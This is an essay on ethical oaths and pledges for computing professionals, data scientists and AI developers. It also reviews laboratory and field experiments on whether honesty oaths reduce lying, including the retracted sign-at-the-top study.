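Programmers had been debating an oath for at least 17 years when Hannah Fry included computer engineers in hers. In May 2002 rhysweatherley, in *First, Do No Harm*, asked readers of the technology site Slashdot whether spyware and spam meant programmers now needed an oath, and how to protect those who refused to write harmful code from being fired. Phillip Laplante, a software engineering professor at Penn State, discussed a Hippocratic oath for software developers in the magazine ACM Queue in 2004. Glyph (2005), in *Ethics for Programmers*, argued for the doctors' maxim of doing no harm and called the code of conduct of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) "sophomoric". Researchers later tested the ACM's ethics code in an experiment.

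### Competence and care

The Pledge of the Computing Professional, which copies the American engineers' ring ceremony, probably has the most ceremonies of any computing oath. Seventeen people from universities and industry founded it in 2009. Their account, *The Pledge of the Computing Professional*, explains that computing degrees already taught ethics but had no rite of passage to make students reflect on becoming professionals. Three American universities held the first ceremonies in May 2011, according to Tennessee Tech's *The Pledge of the Computing Professional*.

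Graduates who take the *Pledge of the Computing Professional* declare "I am a Computing Professional" and acknowledge that their work affects people's lives. In Cleveland State University's text, they promise to act with integrity, be competent, be honest about their limitations, keep learning throughout their lives, and take part only in honorable and upstanding endeavors. They also promise "always" to use their skills for the public good, whereas American engineers promise to do so only when needed. Taken literally, this would seem to rule out a job writing betting software, but graduates decide for themselves what the public good is.

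Each graduate receives a pin that spells "HONOR" in ASCII, the numerical code computers use for letters. As with the engineers' ring, there are no dues or meetings afterwards, according to Towson University's *The Pledge of the Computing Professional*. New campuses have kept joining, including Buffalo in 2018 (University at Buffalo's *Pledge to Professionalism*). In April 2026, 175 students, staff and alumni attended a joint ceremony for engineers and programmers in Ohio (University of Akron's *Engineering and computing students mark milestone with professional oath and pledge ceremonies*, 2026). Nearly 300 students took part in a similar ceremony at Rice University (*‘It’s about what you do with what you learn’*). Both figures combine programmers and engineers.

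Khoury College, Northeastern University's computing college, wrote its own oath. It introduces the oath to all students when they enrol, includes it in their courses, and has all graduates read it aloud at commencement. This comes close to Rotblat's idea of combining a pledge with ethics courses. One of the oath's first promises, to remember one's "special obligations to all my fellow human beings", comes from Lasagna's medical oath.

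Robert Martin, an American programmer and author, published a much more technical oath in November 2015. Programmers who take it promise not to produce harmful code, to make their code their best work, and to prove with each release that every part of it works. They also promise to release small changes often, keep improving the code, keep productivity high, make sure colleagues can cover for one another, give honest estimates and never stop learning. OCSMag's *Codes of Conduct* prints most of the text.

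Martin (2015), in *Prelude to a Profession*, explained his reasons nine days later. Volkswagen's American chief executive had just blamed programmers for the code that let its cars cheat on emissions tests. Martin thought society would eventually impose a profession on programmers if they did not form one themselves, and that an oath was a first step. He admitted he would have strongly opposed the idea a few years earlier.

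Martin's oath would have done little to prevent the Volkswagen fraud. Like the Canadian engineers' Obligation, it is mostly about workmanship, and software that cheats can be thoroughly tested and easy to maintain. Only the promise about harm clearly applies, and Martin (2014) had written that programmers would have to interpret harm "according to their own moral code". He accepted that some would think working on weapons was the best way to prevent harm. A programmer who thought the emissions limits were pointless could therefore have written the cheating code with a clear conscience.

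Other programmers objected more to the technical promises. Gregory Brown, in a summary that Ron Jeffries published, argued that three of them had a fixed up-front cost and a variable benefit. This is reasonable, because a start-up testing an idea it may drop next month has less need for proof that every line works than a company making pacemakers. Loukides (2015), in *Programming, oaths, and users*, complained that the oath left out the customer. mikealdo (2016), in *The Programmers Oath and my perspective*, liked the oath as an unwritten set of rules but would not sign it, because developers cannot control some of the constraints they work under. The number of programmers who have taken the oath is unconfirmed.

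### Refusing to build a registry

During his 2016 campaign, Donald Trump vowed to create a database to monitor Muslims in the United States. Leigh Honeywell, then a security manager at the messaging company Slack, left a meeting of technology workers that November wondering how they could influence their employers. She and more than 50 others produced the Never Again pledge and published it on 13 December, the day before executives from ten large companies met Trump.

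According to Software Ethics Casebook's *Never Again pledge*, signers "refuse to build a database of people" based on their religious beliefs and refuse to facilitate mass deportations. They promise to press their companies to collect and keep less data that could help anyone target people by religion or ethnicity. ANCA's *Tech Leaders Cite Armenian Genocide in Pledge Rejecting Registries* reported that signers would resign if their employers forced them to misuse data.

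The pledge had about 60 signatures when it appeared. Fortune (2016) reported more than 100 that day, including employees of Google, Twitter and Salesforce, and Mic's *Tech workers vow not to build Muslim registry* reported more than 500 the next day. It closed with nearly 3,000 signatures, which volunteers verified by hand. The organisers explain in neveragain.tech's *About the pledge organizers* that they wanted a specific promise because empty gestures can stop people from doing anything substantial. They warned that signers could lose their jobs or face harassment, and asked supporters not to pressure anyone to sign. That request partly addresses Jack Ruina's objection to peer pressure in the Star Wars boycott.

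Within days Apple, Google and Uber said they would not help to build a Muslim registry. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, called the activism effective, but it was not a neutral judge, since it had by then hired Honeywell. The pledge probably helped, though journalists were pressing the companies before it existed. The Intercept had already reported that only Twitter, of nine large companies, had publicly refused to help. Employees at Google and Comcast later walked out over Trump's ban on immigration from several mainly Muslim countries, and nearly 100 companies backed a legal challenge to it. These protests went beyond what the pledge required. It is unconfirmed whether any signer resigned because of the pledge.

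The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, collected more signatures for a pledge not to take part in developing lethal autonomous weapons, which attack people without a human deciding to kill them. By June 2022, 3,806 individuals and 274 organisations had signed, according to *Do scientists need an AI Hippocratic oath?* (D'Agostino, 2022). The promise is clear for someone who works at a drone company, but less so for a researcher who publishes a better way to recognise objects in photographs.

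*An Ethics Oath for Scientists and Engineers?*, a post on a forum about humane technology, drew on the Young Pugwash oath and tried to extend the refusal to do harmful work to information systems. Signers would not work on systems that "have the effect" of damaging society by spreading untruths or holding back the truth, or on systems that damage people's "security of mind", and they would speak out if they knew of any. The word "effect" covers unintended harm, which the Student Pugwash ban does not. The author saw that a ban on influencing people would rule out all advertising, but "security of mind" is hardly easier to define. The post attracted only a few replies.

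### Fairness and consequences

In 2018 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, proposed a Data Science Oath. The committee argued in its interim report, *Envisioning the Data Science Discipline*, that data scientists affect people throughout society and that the line between public and private data was blurring. It adapted Lasagna's medical oath clause by clause and asked the public for comments.

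In the final text, which Teach Data Science sets beside Lasagna's, data scientists promise to respect the privacy of the people in their data and to admit what they do not know. They also promise to remember that data "represent real people and situations" and that their work may have unintended consequences such as poverty and inequality. The commitment to "always look for a path to fair treatment and nondiscrimination" is weak, because a data scientist whose lending model rejects too many applicants from poor districts could search for a fairer model, fail to find one and release the original without breaking the promise.

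The interim version had also warned against "data-fishing", searching through data until something looks significant. The final version replaced this with a promise to avoid misrepresenting data and results. The new wording covers more kinds of dishonesty but no longer names a specific practice that a colleague could recognise.

The National Academies' *Data Science for Undergraduates* (2018) includes an oath for data scientists in an appendix. The committee hoped the oath would provoke discussion and called it "necessary but not sufficient". It formally recommended that data scientists adopt a code of ethics, which members of professional societies would affirm. Like the AAAS and ICSU, it thus put a code before an oath. It is unconfirmed whether any university has used the oath at graduation.

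Eubanks (2018) wrote a sharper oath that February in *A Hippocratic Oath for Data Science*. Data scientists who take it promise to link systems to meet people's needs rather than to make surveillance ubiquitous, and they promise not to collect data for its own sake.

Microsoft executives Brad Smith and Harry Shum also raised the idea in the foreword to the company's *The Future Computed* (2018), though Microsoft did not write an oath. They asked whether coders might one day have a Hippocratic Oath and answered, "That could make sense." Smith was firmer in Singapore later that year, saying Microsoft had begun to call for an oath under which the people who design AI would ensure that it does no harm. He said students around the world were drafting versions.

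Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, noticed the suggestion and adapted the medical oath for AI practitioners in March 2018. Those who take his oath promise to prevent harm whenever they can and not to play God. They also promise to remember that they are dealing with "human beings" and not "mere zeros and ones", and that their software may affect a person's freedom, family or finances. VentureBeat's *For the sake of us all, AI practitioners need a Hippocratic oath* (2018) reports that Etzioni wanted universities to require students to recite the oath before graduating. No university is known to have done so.

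### Aaronson's "nerdocratic oath"

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote *A nerdocratic oath* in August 2019 after seeing people discuss the idea of an oath on Facebook. He broadly supported an oath for people in science and technology, but preferred to write his own because he suspected that some advocates held a worldview that makes "STEM nerds almost uniquely responsible for the world's evils".

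His suspicion would be partly fair to a later proposal. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) argues that the AI problem lies mainly with its creators, although she also blames companies that tell engineers not to build better systems. But an oath for one group need not imply that its members are unusually wicked, since doctors swear one and hardly anyone thinks this is because they cause most of the world's suffering.

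The first four of Aaronson's ten promises have the most to do with independence of judgement:

1. He will never let anyone make him "a cog", and will do his part in a project only if satisfied that its broader goals are at worst morally neutral.
2. If people use his tools for evil, he will be horrified as soon as he learns of it. He may still decide that the good outweighs the bad, but will watch for self-serving bias.
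3. He will hold telling the truth and exposing falsehoods among his highest values.
4. He will "make a stink, resign, leak to the press, sabotage" rather than quietly go along with decisions that violate his values.

The rest include supporting his students, treating people as individuals, answering accusations publicly, and trying to prevent catastrophes if he ever has the chance.

One of Aaronson's readers pointed out that following one's values is not always good. The reader imagined a man who joins a laboratory hoping to develop germ weapons and quits in disgust when he learns it is researching cancer. Aaronson replied that a general oath could not list the right values without taking sides between ideologies, so it could only prescribe checks on whether people were living up to their own. He thought such checks would do more good than harm as long as most people share basic moral intuitions,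 and he took wrongdoers' efforts to hide their actions as evidence that most people do share them. This argument applies to someone who falsifies a safety test and hides it, but not to someone who is proud of a weapon that other people find monstrous.

Another reader said the oath would suit almost any profession and considered this a strength. A third agreed with most of the oath but thought it would be demeaning to pledge it in public. Aaronson did not organise a ceremony or collect signatures.

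### Later oaths for AI developers

Nikolaos Siafakas, a physician at the University of Crete who also works in its computer science department, published a much more ambitious text, *Do we need a Hippocratic Oath for artificial intelligence scientists?*, in AI Magazine in 2021. He argued that earlier oaths for scientists had failed perhaps because they came after the atomic bomb, whereas AI scientists could still swear theirs before anyone built a machine more intelligent than humans. Timing may have mattered, but his oath, unlike the engineers' ceremonies, also had no organisation behind it.

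People who take the oath promise to make AI beneficial and safe, to consider the consequences of every action for humankind, and never to use AI to develop lethal weapons. They also promise to improve human life "everywhere in the universe" and to take all necessary steps to prevent misconduct "even if my life is in danger", though few graduates could sincerely promise to risk their lives over a colleague's misconduct.

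Dana Suskind, a surgeon at the University of Chicago, had the idea for a "Hinton Oath" at her son's white coat ceremony. She named it after Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who has warned that people may lose control of AI. Her article *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here’s What It Should Say* (Suskind, 2025) offered nine promises as a starting point for people who know the field better. Engineers would promise to favour "human agency and connection" when unsure about harm, disclose the sources of their training data, and ask, before releasing a system, who benefits and who bears the risks.

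Two of her promises are outright bans, which makes them more useful than a promise to improve human life, but both are probably broader than she meant. In the first, engineers promise not to create tools that people cannot oversee, control "or reverse". This would arguably forbid releasing a model for anyone to download, because the company could not take back the copies. In the second, they promise not to build systems designed to deceive, "including deepfakes", which might rule out software that makes an actor look younger in a film.

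*The Oath of Researchers and Developers* (Gams, 2025), an editorial in the Slovenian journal Informatica, covers misleading studies and fake news as well as irresponsible technology. Matjaž Gams, of the Jožef Stefan Institute in Ljubljana, found existing codes vague, so he accompanied his oath with concrete examples of ethical dilemmas. Examples are a good idea because people who have sworn to be responsible can compare their own situations with them.

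The Oxford Oath for AI practitioners has involved more people. The Oxford Collaboration on Theology and Artificial Intelligence (OCTAI) began it after engineers in the industry showed interest. Theologians, philosophers, scientists and engineers discussed it at round tables for a year, then people from industry helped revise it, according to OCTAI's *Methodology*. The preamble commits signers to the dignity of every human being and denies that intelligence gives AI systems the same moral worth as humans. The oath is still a public draft, and the group plans to arrange a formal way of taking it, according to OCTAI's *Oxford Oath and open letter text*. The 97 people on OCTAI's *Oxford Open Letter on AI* have signed the preamble but have not sworn the oath.

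### One component of a surveillance system

An engineer works for a company that sells software to the police. Her manager asks her to improve the component that checks whether two records, such as a driving licence and a bus pass, belong to the same person. Hospitals use similar software to avoid mixing up patients. Other teams are working on the cameras and face recognition, and the finished system will show officers where anyone in the city has been.

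A programmer who has signed the Never Again pledge must refuse to help a customer build a list of Muslims, even if her own code never mentions religion. It is less clear whether she must refuse to work on a system that records everyone's movements and has no field for religion, although a police officer could use it to find everyone who visits a mosque on Fridays. Her promise to press for less data collection does apply to that system, so she could take the assignment and argue that the company should delete records of journeys after a few days. If the company later made her help the police target worshippers, she would have to resign.

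Aaronson's oath applies as soon as she receives the assignment, because she may not do her part until she is satisfied about the goals of the whole project. She cannot excuse herself by saying that she only matches records. If her manager will not tell her what the component is for, she has to decline. If she is told that the police want to find missing children and she believes it, she may accept, but a colleague who expects the police to follow protesters must refuse. The two are in the same position as the physicists who disagreed about radar under the Buenos Aires Oath.

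Suppose she accepts, and a year later the police do follow protesters. Aaronson's second promise requires her to reconsider, and the fourth lets her object, resign, leak or sabotage. Sabotage would be a terrible choice here, because a sabotaged component could match the wrong records and get an innocent person arrested. Eubanks's promise about surveillance would have given her a clearer reason to refuse at the start, whatever the police intended.

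### Objections specific to software

A programmer's refusal may not stop the project. In the 2002 Slashdot debate, one reader predicted that an employer would dismiss a programmer who refused and hire one of ten others willing to do the work. Another replied that this assumed 91% unemployment, with ten of every eleven programmers out of work. The reply is fair when programmers are scarce. But one of Aaronson's readers, the sole earner in his family, recalled how hard it was to find work in Silicon Valley in 2002 and thought the promise to resign ignored people who could lose their homes.

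Employers also set the goals. Mannell, Fordyce and Jethani argue in *Oaths and the ethics of automated data* (2023) that an oath is an individual solution to a systemic problem, and would mostly penalise workers while the companies that profit from data escape responsibility. One of Aaronson's readers similarly wanted chief executives and board members to swear first. The forum draft partly addresses this objection with a second version, in which investors promise not to fund harmful companies.

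Smith did not want the oath to replace regulation, though the criticism might seem especially apt for Microsoft, which suggested an oath for the kind of people it employs. In Microsoft's *Technology, ethics and the law*, he argued that if the world relies on ethics alone, "only ethical people will design AI systems ethically", and that governments must also put the principles into law.

Divided labour makes it easy for developers not to think about the people their work affects. Valerie Pasquarella, an environmental scientist and visiting researcher at Google, told D'Agostino that AI developers may never meet those people. Cathy O'Neil made a similar point in *To work for society, data scientists need a hippocratic oath with teeth*, and said that data scientists have "a technical ability without wisdom". Aaronson's first promise addresses this problem well because it makes each developer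 responsible for asking about the whole project, but it depends on the employer answering honestly.

Reuse is a harder problem, because the record-matching component could go to a hospital this year and a secret police force the next. Mannell and colleagues add that people have often failed to recognise harms from data, which makes it hard to promise to do no harm. One of Aaronson's readers argued that the worst harms come from things that looked purely good at first, and that an oath might make people less alert to them. Developers can at least promise, as Aaronson does, to reconsider when they learn of a misuse. This promise is most useful when their company still runs the software and can cut off a customer, because developers who have published the code for anyone to copy can only warn people.

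The main difference from medicine is that doctors need a licence. Pasquarella noted that AI developers do not, though she still thought an oath would be a step in the right direction. Siafakas wanted people who break his oath to risk losing the right to work in AI, but nobody currently grants that right. Mannell and colleagues pointed out that people who handle data lack a clear shared professional identity, which leaves it uncertain who could punish a breach.

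Sharma proposes creating the profession by requiring engineers to hold a licence to build commercial AI products, having them agree on technical and ethical standards for each field, and letting them police themselves. This would also answer the Slashdot objection better than any oath. A company that dismissed an engineer for refusing to break the standards would have to replace her with another licensed engineer, who would risk losing their own licence by agreeing to break them.

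The scheme would be hard to set up. AI developers work in farming, finance, medicine and the armed forces, and a licence for commercial products might not cover military ones. Engineers who regulate themselves may also be lenient with their colleagues. Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, was still arguing for the scheme in October 2026, when *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers* (Gosier, 2026) described it as an ethics code that would help developers resist pressure for profit. Despite the title of Sharma's article, the licence is more important to her plan than a promise.

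## Whether taking an oath changes conduct

An oath could make people more honest for the next few minutes, change how they behave over a career, or change how members see their profession. Nearly all the experiments concern the first of these effects. Participants at the AAAS meeting in 2000 who objected that an oath would be ineffective could have meant any of the three.

### Lying in the laboratory

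In *Truth-telling under Oath* (2019), Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues had pairs of people play a game at a laboratory in Montpellier. A computer rolled a die and showed the result to one player, the sender, who then reported a number, true or false, to the other, the receiver. The receiver chose a number, and the payoffs depended on whether it matched the die. In one version, a successful lie gained the sender 1 point and lost the receiver 5. In another, it gained both players 10.

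Before the game, the researchers invited half of the senders to sign a "solemn oath", swearing on their honour to tell the truth throughout the experiment, and 115 of the 120 agreed. The researchers also gave senders either neutral instructions, which referred only to choosing a message, or explicit ones, which described a false message as a lie. In the main experiment, 240 senders made four decisions each, and in a follow-up, 224 new senders made one each.

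| Instructions | Lies without oath | Lies with oath |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, four decisions | 34.2% | 30.4% |
| Explicit, four decisions | 25.4% | 17.1% |
| Neutral, one decision | 43.9% | 27.3% |
| Explicit, one decision | 33.3% | 12.7% |

In the main experiment, the oath reduced lying slightly under neutral instructions, a drop that could easily be chance. Under explicit instructions, it cut lying by a third. The paper's abstract reports a reduction of half, but that figure compares 34.2% with 17.1% and so includes the effect of the instructions as well as the oath. The oath had a larger effect in the follow-up, where senders could not tell themselves that three other decisions would make up for a lie.

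Among senders who lied under neutrally worded instructions, those who had sworn an oath took a median of 37 seconds to decide, compared with 31 seconds for those who had not. Jacquemet and colleagues conclude that these senders knew they were lying but thought the game allowed it. A supervisor who tells a student to "leave out the outlier" is also using neutral language. An oath may therefore work better after a course that has taught students to call such an omission falsification. Rotterdam's students took their oath after such a course.

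The effect of an oath also depends on the type of lie. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2021), 33% of future managers who took no oath told selfish lies, and 79% told lies that benefited both players. The oath reduced selfish lies by 70%, but it reduced mutually beneficial lies by only 14%, which was not statistically significant. People seem to find it easier to break their word when they think the lie does some good.

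### Twenty-one oaths compared

*Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, Nature Human Behaviour, 2024) reports a much larger experiment. Its preprint, *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (2024), gives the results for every oath. Researchers in the field suggested 98 ways of using oaths and narrowed them to 20, and the team added a basic promise of honesty. The team then recruited 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, about 1,000 for each oath and 953 who took none.

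Participants earned an average of 49 pence by sorting numbers into odd and even. They then reported their income and paid 35% of the reported amount in "tax", which went to the Red Cross. Underreporting let them keep more of the money. On average, people who saw an oath reported 86.2% of their income, against 82.3% for those who did not. The effect was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people vary).

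These are some of the results by wording:

| Oath | Income reported | People who under-reported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| Basic promise to give honest information | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| Promise of honesty about income from the sorting task | 89.7% | 18.5% |
| Basic promise, plus "misreporting is forbidden" | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| Basic promise, plus a warning that lying takes money from the Red Cross | 88.5% | 22.2% |
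| Basic promise, sworn "upon my honor" | 84.5% | 28.1% |
| Basic promise, plus "I am an honest person" | 84.7% | 27.8% |
| Basic promise, to earn the trust of fellow citizens | 82.7% | 28.8% |

Ten of the 21 oaths clearly beat having no oath, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points in the team's statistical model. The most successful named the act in question or made the rule clear. Appeals to honour, character and trust did little. The exact ranking is uncertain, because no oath clearly beat the basic promise once the team allowed for the number of comparisons. The researchers' predictions of which oaths would work best barely correlated with the results (0.07).

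This is mildly encouraging for oaths that name particular acts, such as the Canadian engineer's promise not to pass faulty material or the NOVA promise to use statistics rigorously. It is less encouraging for the Johns Hopkins promise never to violate public trust. But the participants were anonymous and online, whereas a graduate may swear in front of family and professors. Zickfeld and colleagues suggest that appeals to reputation might work better in public.

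The results on timing are more worrying for anyone who wants a graduation oath to last. People who took no oath declared 82.3% of their income. Those who took one just before reporting their income declared 87.4%, while those who took one before the number-sorting task, which lasted two minutes at most, declared 85.0%. About half of the gain had gone by the end of the task.

The experiment also had no group that read the same words without promising anything, so some of the benefit may have come from the reminder that misreporting was forbidden. A notice on the screen might have worked as well.

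Experiments have produced different results on which liars an oath affects. In *Who'll stop lying under oath?* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2020), which also used tax games, the oath reduced the number of people who hid part of their income but not the number of chronic liars. In the larger experiment, the most successful oath roughly halved the share who declared no income, from 9.4% to 4.8%, while the basic promise reduced it only to 8.4%. The larger sample is a reason to give the second result more weight, though the halving comes from the best of 21 oaths.

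### Partners and real forms

Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2023), in *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, ran seven online studies with 7,566 people in Britain, the United States and Mexico. Participants played games in which they could cheat because nobody could check any individual's answers. An oath lowered the odds of cheating by about a fifth. But when participants also had a commitment to a partner, such as sharing the winnings, the odds were only 5% lower than with neither an oath nor a partner, and that difference could be due to chance. Scientists usually work in teams, so the result with partners is probably a better guide to how an oath would work in a laboratory than the results for people playing alone.

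An earlier meta-analysis of 124 results on oaths, pledges and honour codes had suggested a larger effect, with an average improvement of 0.27 standard deviations. It also found signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to as little as 0.14.

Results outside the laboratory are weaker still. According to Zickfeld and colleagues, field studies of tax evasion, exam cheating and insurance fraud had mixed or null results. They say that asking for a commitment was counterproductive in one field experiment on university exams. Exams are closer to a graduate student's life than a sorting game is, so this result should worry universities that assume an oath can do no harm.

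### Signing at the top of the form

Forms usually ask people to sign at the end that their answers are true. In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people lied less if they signed at the beginning, before they had a chance to cheat. Their paper described two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, and a field experiment with 13,488 car insurance policies. Governments began trying this inexpensive change on their own forms.

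All five researchers later joined two colleagues in a paper that withdrew support for the finding, *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020). It reported six new studies with 5,794 participants, including a repeat of the first laboratory experiment with 1,235 people. The original experiment had found that signing first reduced exaggerated claims by about one standard deviation, a very large effect, but the repeat found a difference of 0.04 standard deviations, which is close to zero.

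Kristal and colleagues also noticed that, before the experiment began, drivers who signed at the bottom had reported about 15,000 more miles on their cars than the other group. They posted the insurance data online. Anonymous researchers downloaded the file and worked with Data Colada, a blog that checks published research, to present the evidence in 2021. The distances that people had supposedly driven were spread evenly between 0 and 50,000 miles, with none above that. Thousands of customers had written down their mileage by hand, yet there was no sign that any of them had rounded it. Half of the rows were near-copies of the other half, in a different font.

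Data Colada concluded that someone had fabricated the data, but could not tell from the file who. The journal retracted the paper that year. Ariely and Mazar were also part of the large team that published the experiment with 21 oaths, but that team registered its plans in advance and made its data public, so outsiders can check the data in the same way.

Both groups in the comparison behind the failed finding had to sign something, so it tested where people sign, not whether a promise helps. Kristal and colleagues explicitly left open whether a promise helps. A small experiment, *Collective Honesty?*, compared a signature at the top with no signature. Two of the 20 people who signed claimed too much, compared with nine of the 23 who did not sign. If one more signer had claimed too much, the result would have been statistically inconclusive.

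The episode also suggests an alternative to the oath, which is to require all scientists to post their data. The fabrication was discovered because the researchers had posted theirs, and such a rule works whether or not scientists have promised to be honest.

### Whether a code changes developers' decisions

The closest experiment for programmers tested a code of conduct instead of an oath. For *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They asked each person to imagine joining a company as a lead developer and to decide what to do in 11 difficult situations, most of them based on questions programmers had posted online.

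About half of the participants learned that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and read a short version of it. The others learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. In a situation resembling the Volkswagen emissions fraud, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to write the cheating software, as were 21 of the 56 who had not.

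The experiment is weak evidence that codes do nothing. With about 50 professionals in each group, it could reliably detect only a very large difference, around 27 percentage points on a question that split opinion. The comparison group had also heard about ethical standards, which may have acted as a reminder. And the participants only reported what they would do, which is not always what people do at work.

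More strikingly, none of the nineteen students who recognised the Volkswagen story would have written the software. Students who keep up with the news may differ from other students in other ways, so the story may not have changed their minds. Still, the result gives some support to Matjaž Gams's decision to accompany his oath with concrete examples.

### Why a tax game says little about refusing a job

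An oath strong enough to keep players honest in the tax game, where honesty cost them about 17 pence, could easily be too weak to make a graduate turn down a job at a missile company. By refusing, the graduate may give up a salary, a visa or the only work available in their field.

Participants in the game also knew what they had earned, and so did the researchers, who could therefore measure each lie exactly. Compliance with the Buenos Aires Oath can't be measured this way. Two physicists who took it reached opposite conclusions about radar, and both kept their word. If half of all oath-takers joined weapons laboratories, it could mean that the oath had failed, or that they had thought carefully and decided their country needed the weapons.

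Refusing a grant isn't a matter of honesty, because someone can accept military money without lying about the research. The closest parallel in the experiments is probably the lie that benefits both players, since a weapons designer often believes the work protects people. The future managers kept telling that kind of lie under oath. In the Max Planck Society's *Oath against tax evasion*, Isabel Thielmann, one of the researchers behind the 21 oaths, said it was difficult to generalise from the game even to real tax evasion. Generalising to a choice of career is much harder.

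A university could test whether a pledge against weapons work changes conduct by inviting a randomly chosen half of its graduating engineers to sign, then finding out where both halves were working five years later. It would have to compare everyone it invited with everyone it did not. Comparing signers with non-signers would be misleading, because people who sign such a pledge were probably less likely to join an arms company in the first place. For the same reason, stories of Graduation Pledge signers who turned down jobs do not show that the pledge changed their decisions.

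### The Dutch bankers' oath

The Netherlands has gone further than any scientific body in enforcing an oath. Since 2015, according to Zickfeld and colleagues, everyone who works in the Dutch financial sector has had to swear to put the interests of clients and society above their own. Bank employees who break the rules that accompany the oath can face disciplinary proceedings. The usual complaint that nothing happens to people who break an oath therefore doesn't apply to Dutch bankers, which makes them a better model for a licensed profession than volunteers in a game.

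It is unconfirmed whether the oath taken by Dutch bankers has improved their behavior. IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) mentions that oath and a similar one for business graduates, but describes the evidence on honesty oaths in general as mixed.

The Dutch bankers' oath is hard to evaluate because it is compulsory, which leaves no group of similar Dutch bankers who have not sworn it. If conduct has improved since 2015, the threat of discipline may be the reason, rather than the oath itself. The number of disciplinary cases is also hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that bankers were behaving worse or that their colleagues had become more willing to report them.

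Because people forget their promises, a better study would test the effect of reminders. Researchers could remind some bankers of the oath just before they advise a client, remind others of the disciplinary rules, and give a third group no reminder. If only the reminder about discipline improved the advice, the promise itself would seem unimportant. The study would show the effect of a recent reminder, but not whether taking the oath once changes conduct over a career.

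### How many PhDs a test would need

The French doctoral oath applies to more than 10,000 new PhDs a year, so it looks like a good opportunity to study conduct over a career. However, such a study would need a huge sample, because serious misconduct is rare, at least as far as anyone detects it.

Suppose that 1% of PhDs who take no oath would be found guilty of serious misconduct within ten years (this figure is illustrative, not measured). Suppose also that the oath prevents a fifth of these cases, lowering the rate to 0.8%. This is generous, since it requires the short-term effect in the seven online studies to last a decade.

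The usual formula for comparing two rates gives the number of people needed in each group:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the rate without the oath and p₂ the rate with it. The factor 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of finding one when none exists. With rates of 1% and 0.8%, the part in square brackets is about 0.0178 and the squared difference is 0.000004, so the study needs about 35,000 people in each group.

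The result depends heavily on the assumed rate:

| Rate without oath | Rate with oath | People per group | Years of French PhDs needed for both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 3,200 | Less than 1 |
| 1% | 0.8% | 35,000 | 7 |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 353,000 | 71 |

Zickfeld and colleagues needed only about 1,000 people per group to detect a change of 3.5 percentage points, because under-reporting was common in their game. If the real rate of proven misconduct is closer to one in a thousand, no country could run the study.

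Testing whether the French doctoral oath changes conduct would be difficult. Researchers would have to choose at random who swears it, which French law does not allow, and then wait ten years after the last person graduated. They could instead compare people who graduated before and after January 2023, when the oath took effect, but any difference might come from the new wording of the doctoral charter, or from better training or checking in the same years.

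The first row of the table is more realistic. Researchers could ask PhDs anonymously about more common faults, such as leaving out inconvenient results, and would need only a few thousand answers. But someone who has sworn to be honest may be more embarrassed to admit these faults, so the oath could appear to work because people lied in the survey.

A doctoral school could avoid some of these problems by studying an outcome it can observe, such as whether students' papers come with complete data. It could randomly assign students to take an oath at the start of their doctorate or only at the end, and then compare the two groups. Assigning whole laboratories together would prevent students in one group from influencing those in the other, but the study would then need more people than the formula gives, because members of a laboratory tend to behave alike.

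### How a profession sees itself

Even if an oath never stops the person who swears it from doing anything, it could persuade newcomers that their colleagues take honesty seriously, or give a profession a standard to argue about. Many organisers of oath ceremonies hope for these effects, but experiments have hardly tested them.

Most existing surveys don't measure whether oaths change conduct. The French doctoral students who welcomed the new oath in a survey were giving their opinion of it, not reporting a change in how they thought of their work. To detect such a change, researchers would need to ask the same questions before and after a field adopted an oath, both in that field and in a similar one that did not adopt one. Departments in North America have adopted oaths at different times, so some could still make this comparison.

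One result from the tax game gives the organisers some support. Two of the ten successful oaths had participants acknowledge either that most people think honest reporting is right or that 89% of participants in similar studies had reported honestly. People who saw either oath reported about 87% of their income. If beliefs about colleagues affect conduct, a ceremony in which a whole department makes the same promise could improve conduct by changing those beliefs. But newcomers also learn what their colleagues believe by watching them, and a student who has sworn to be honest may soon see a supervisor improperly drop a mouse from the data.
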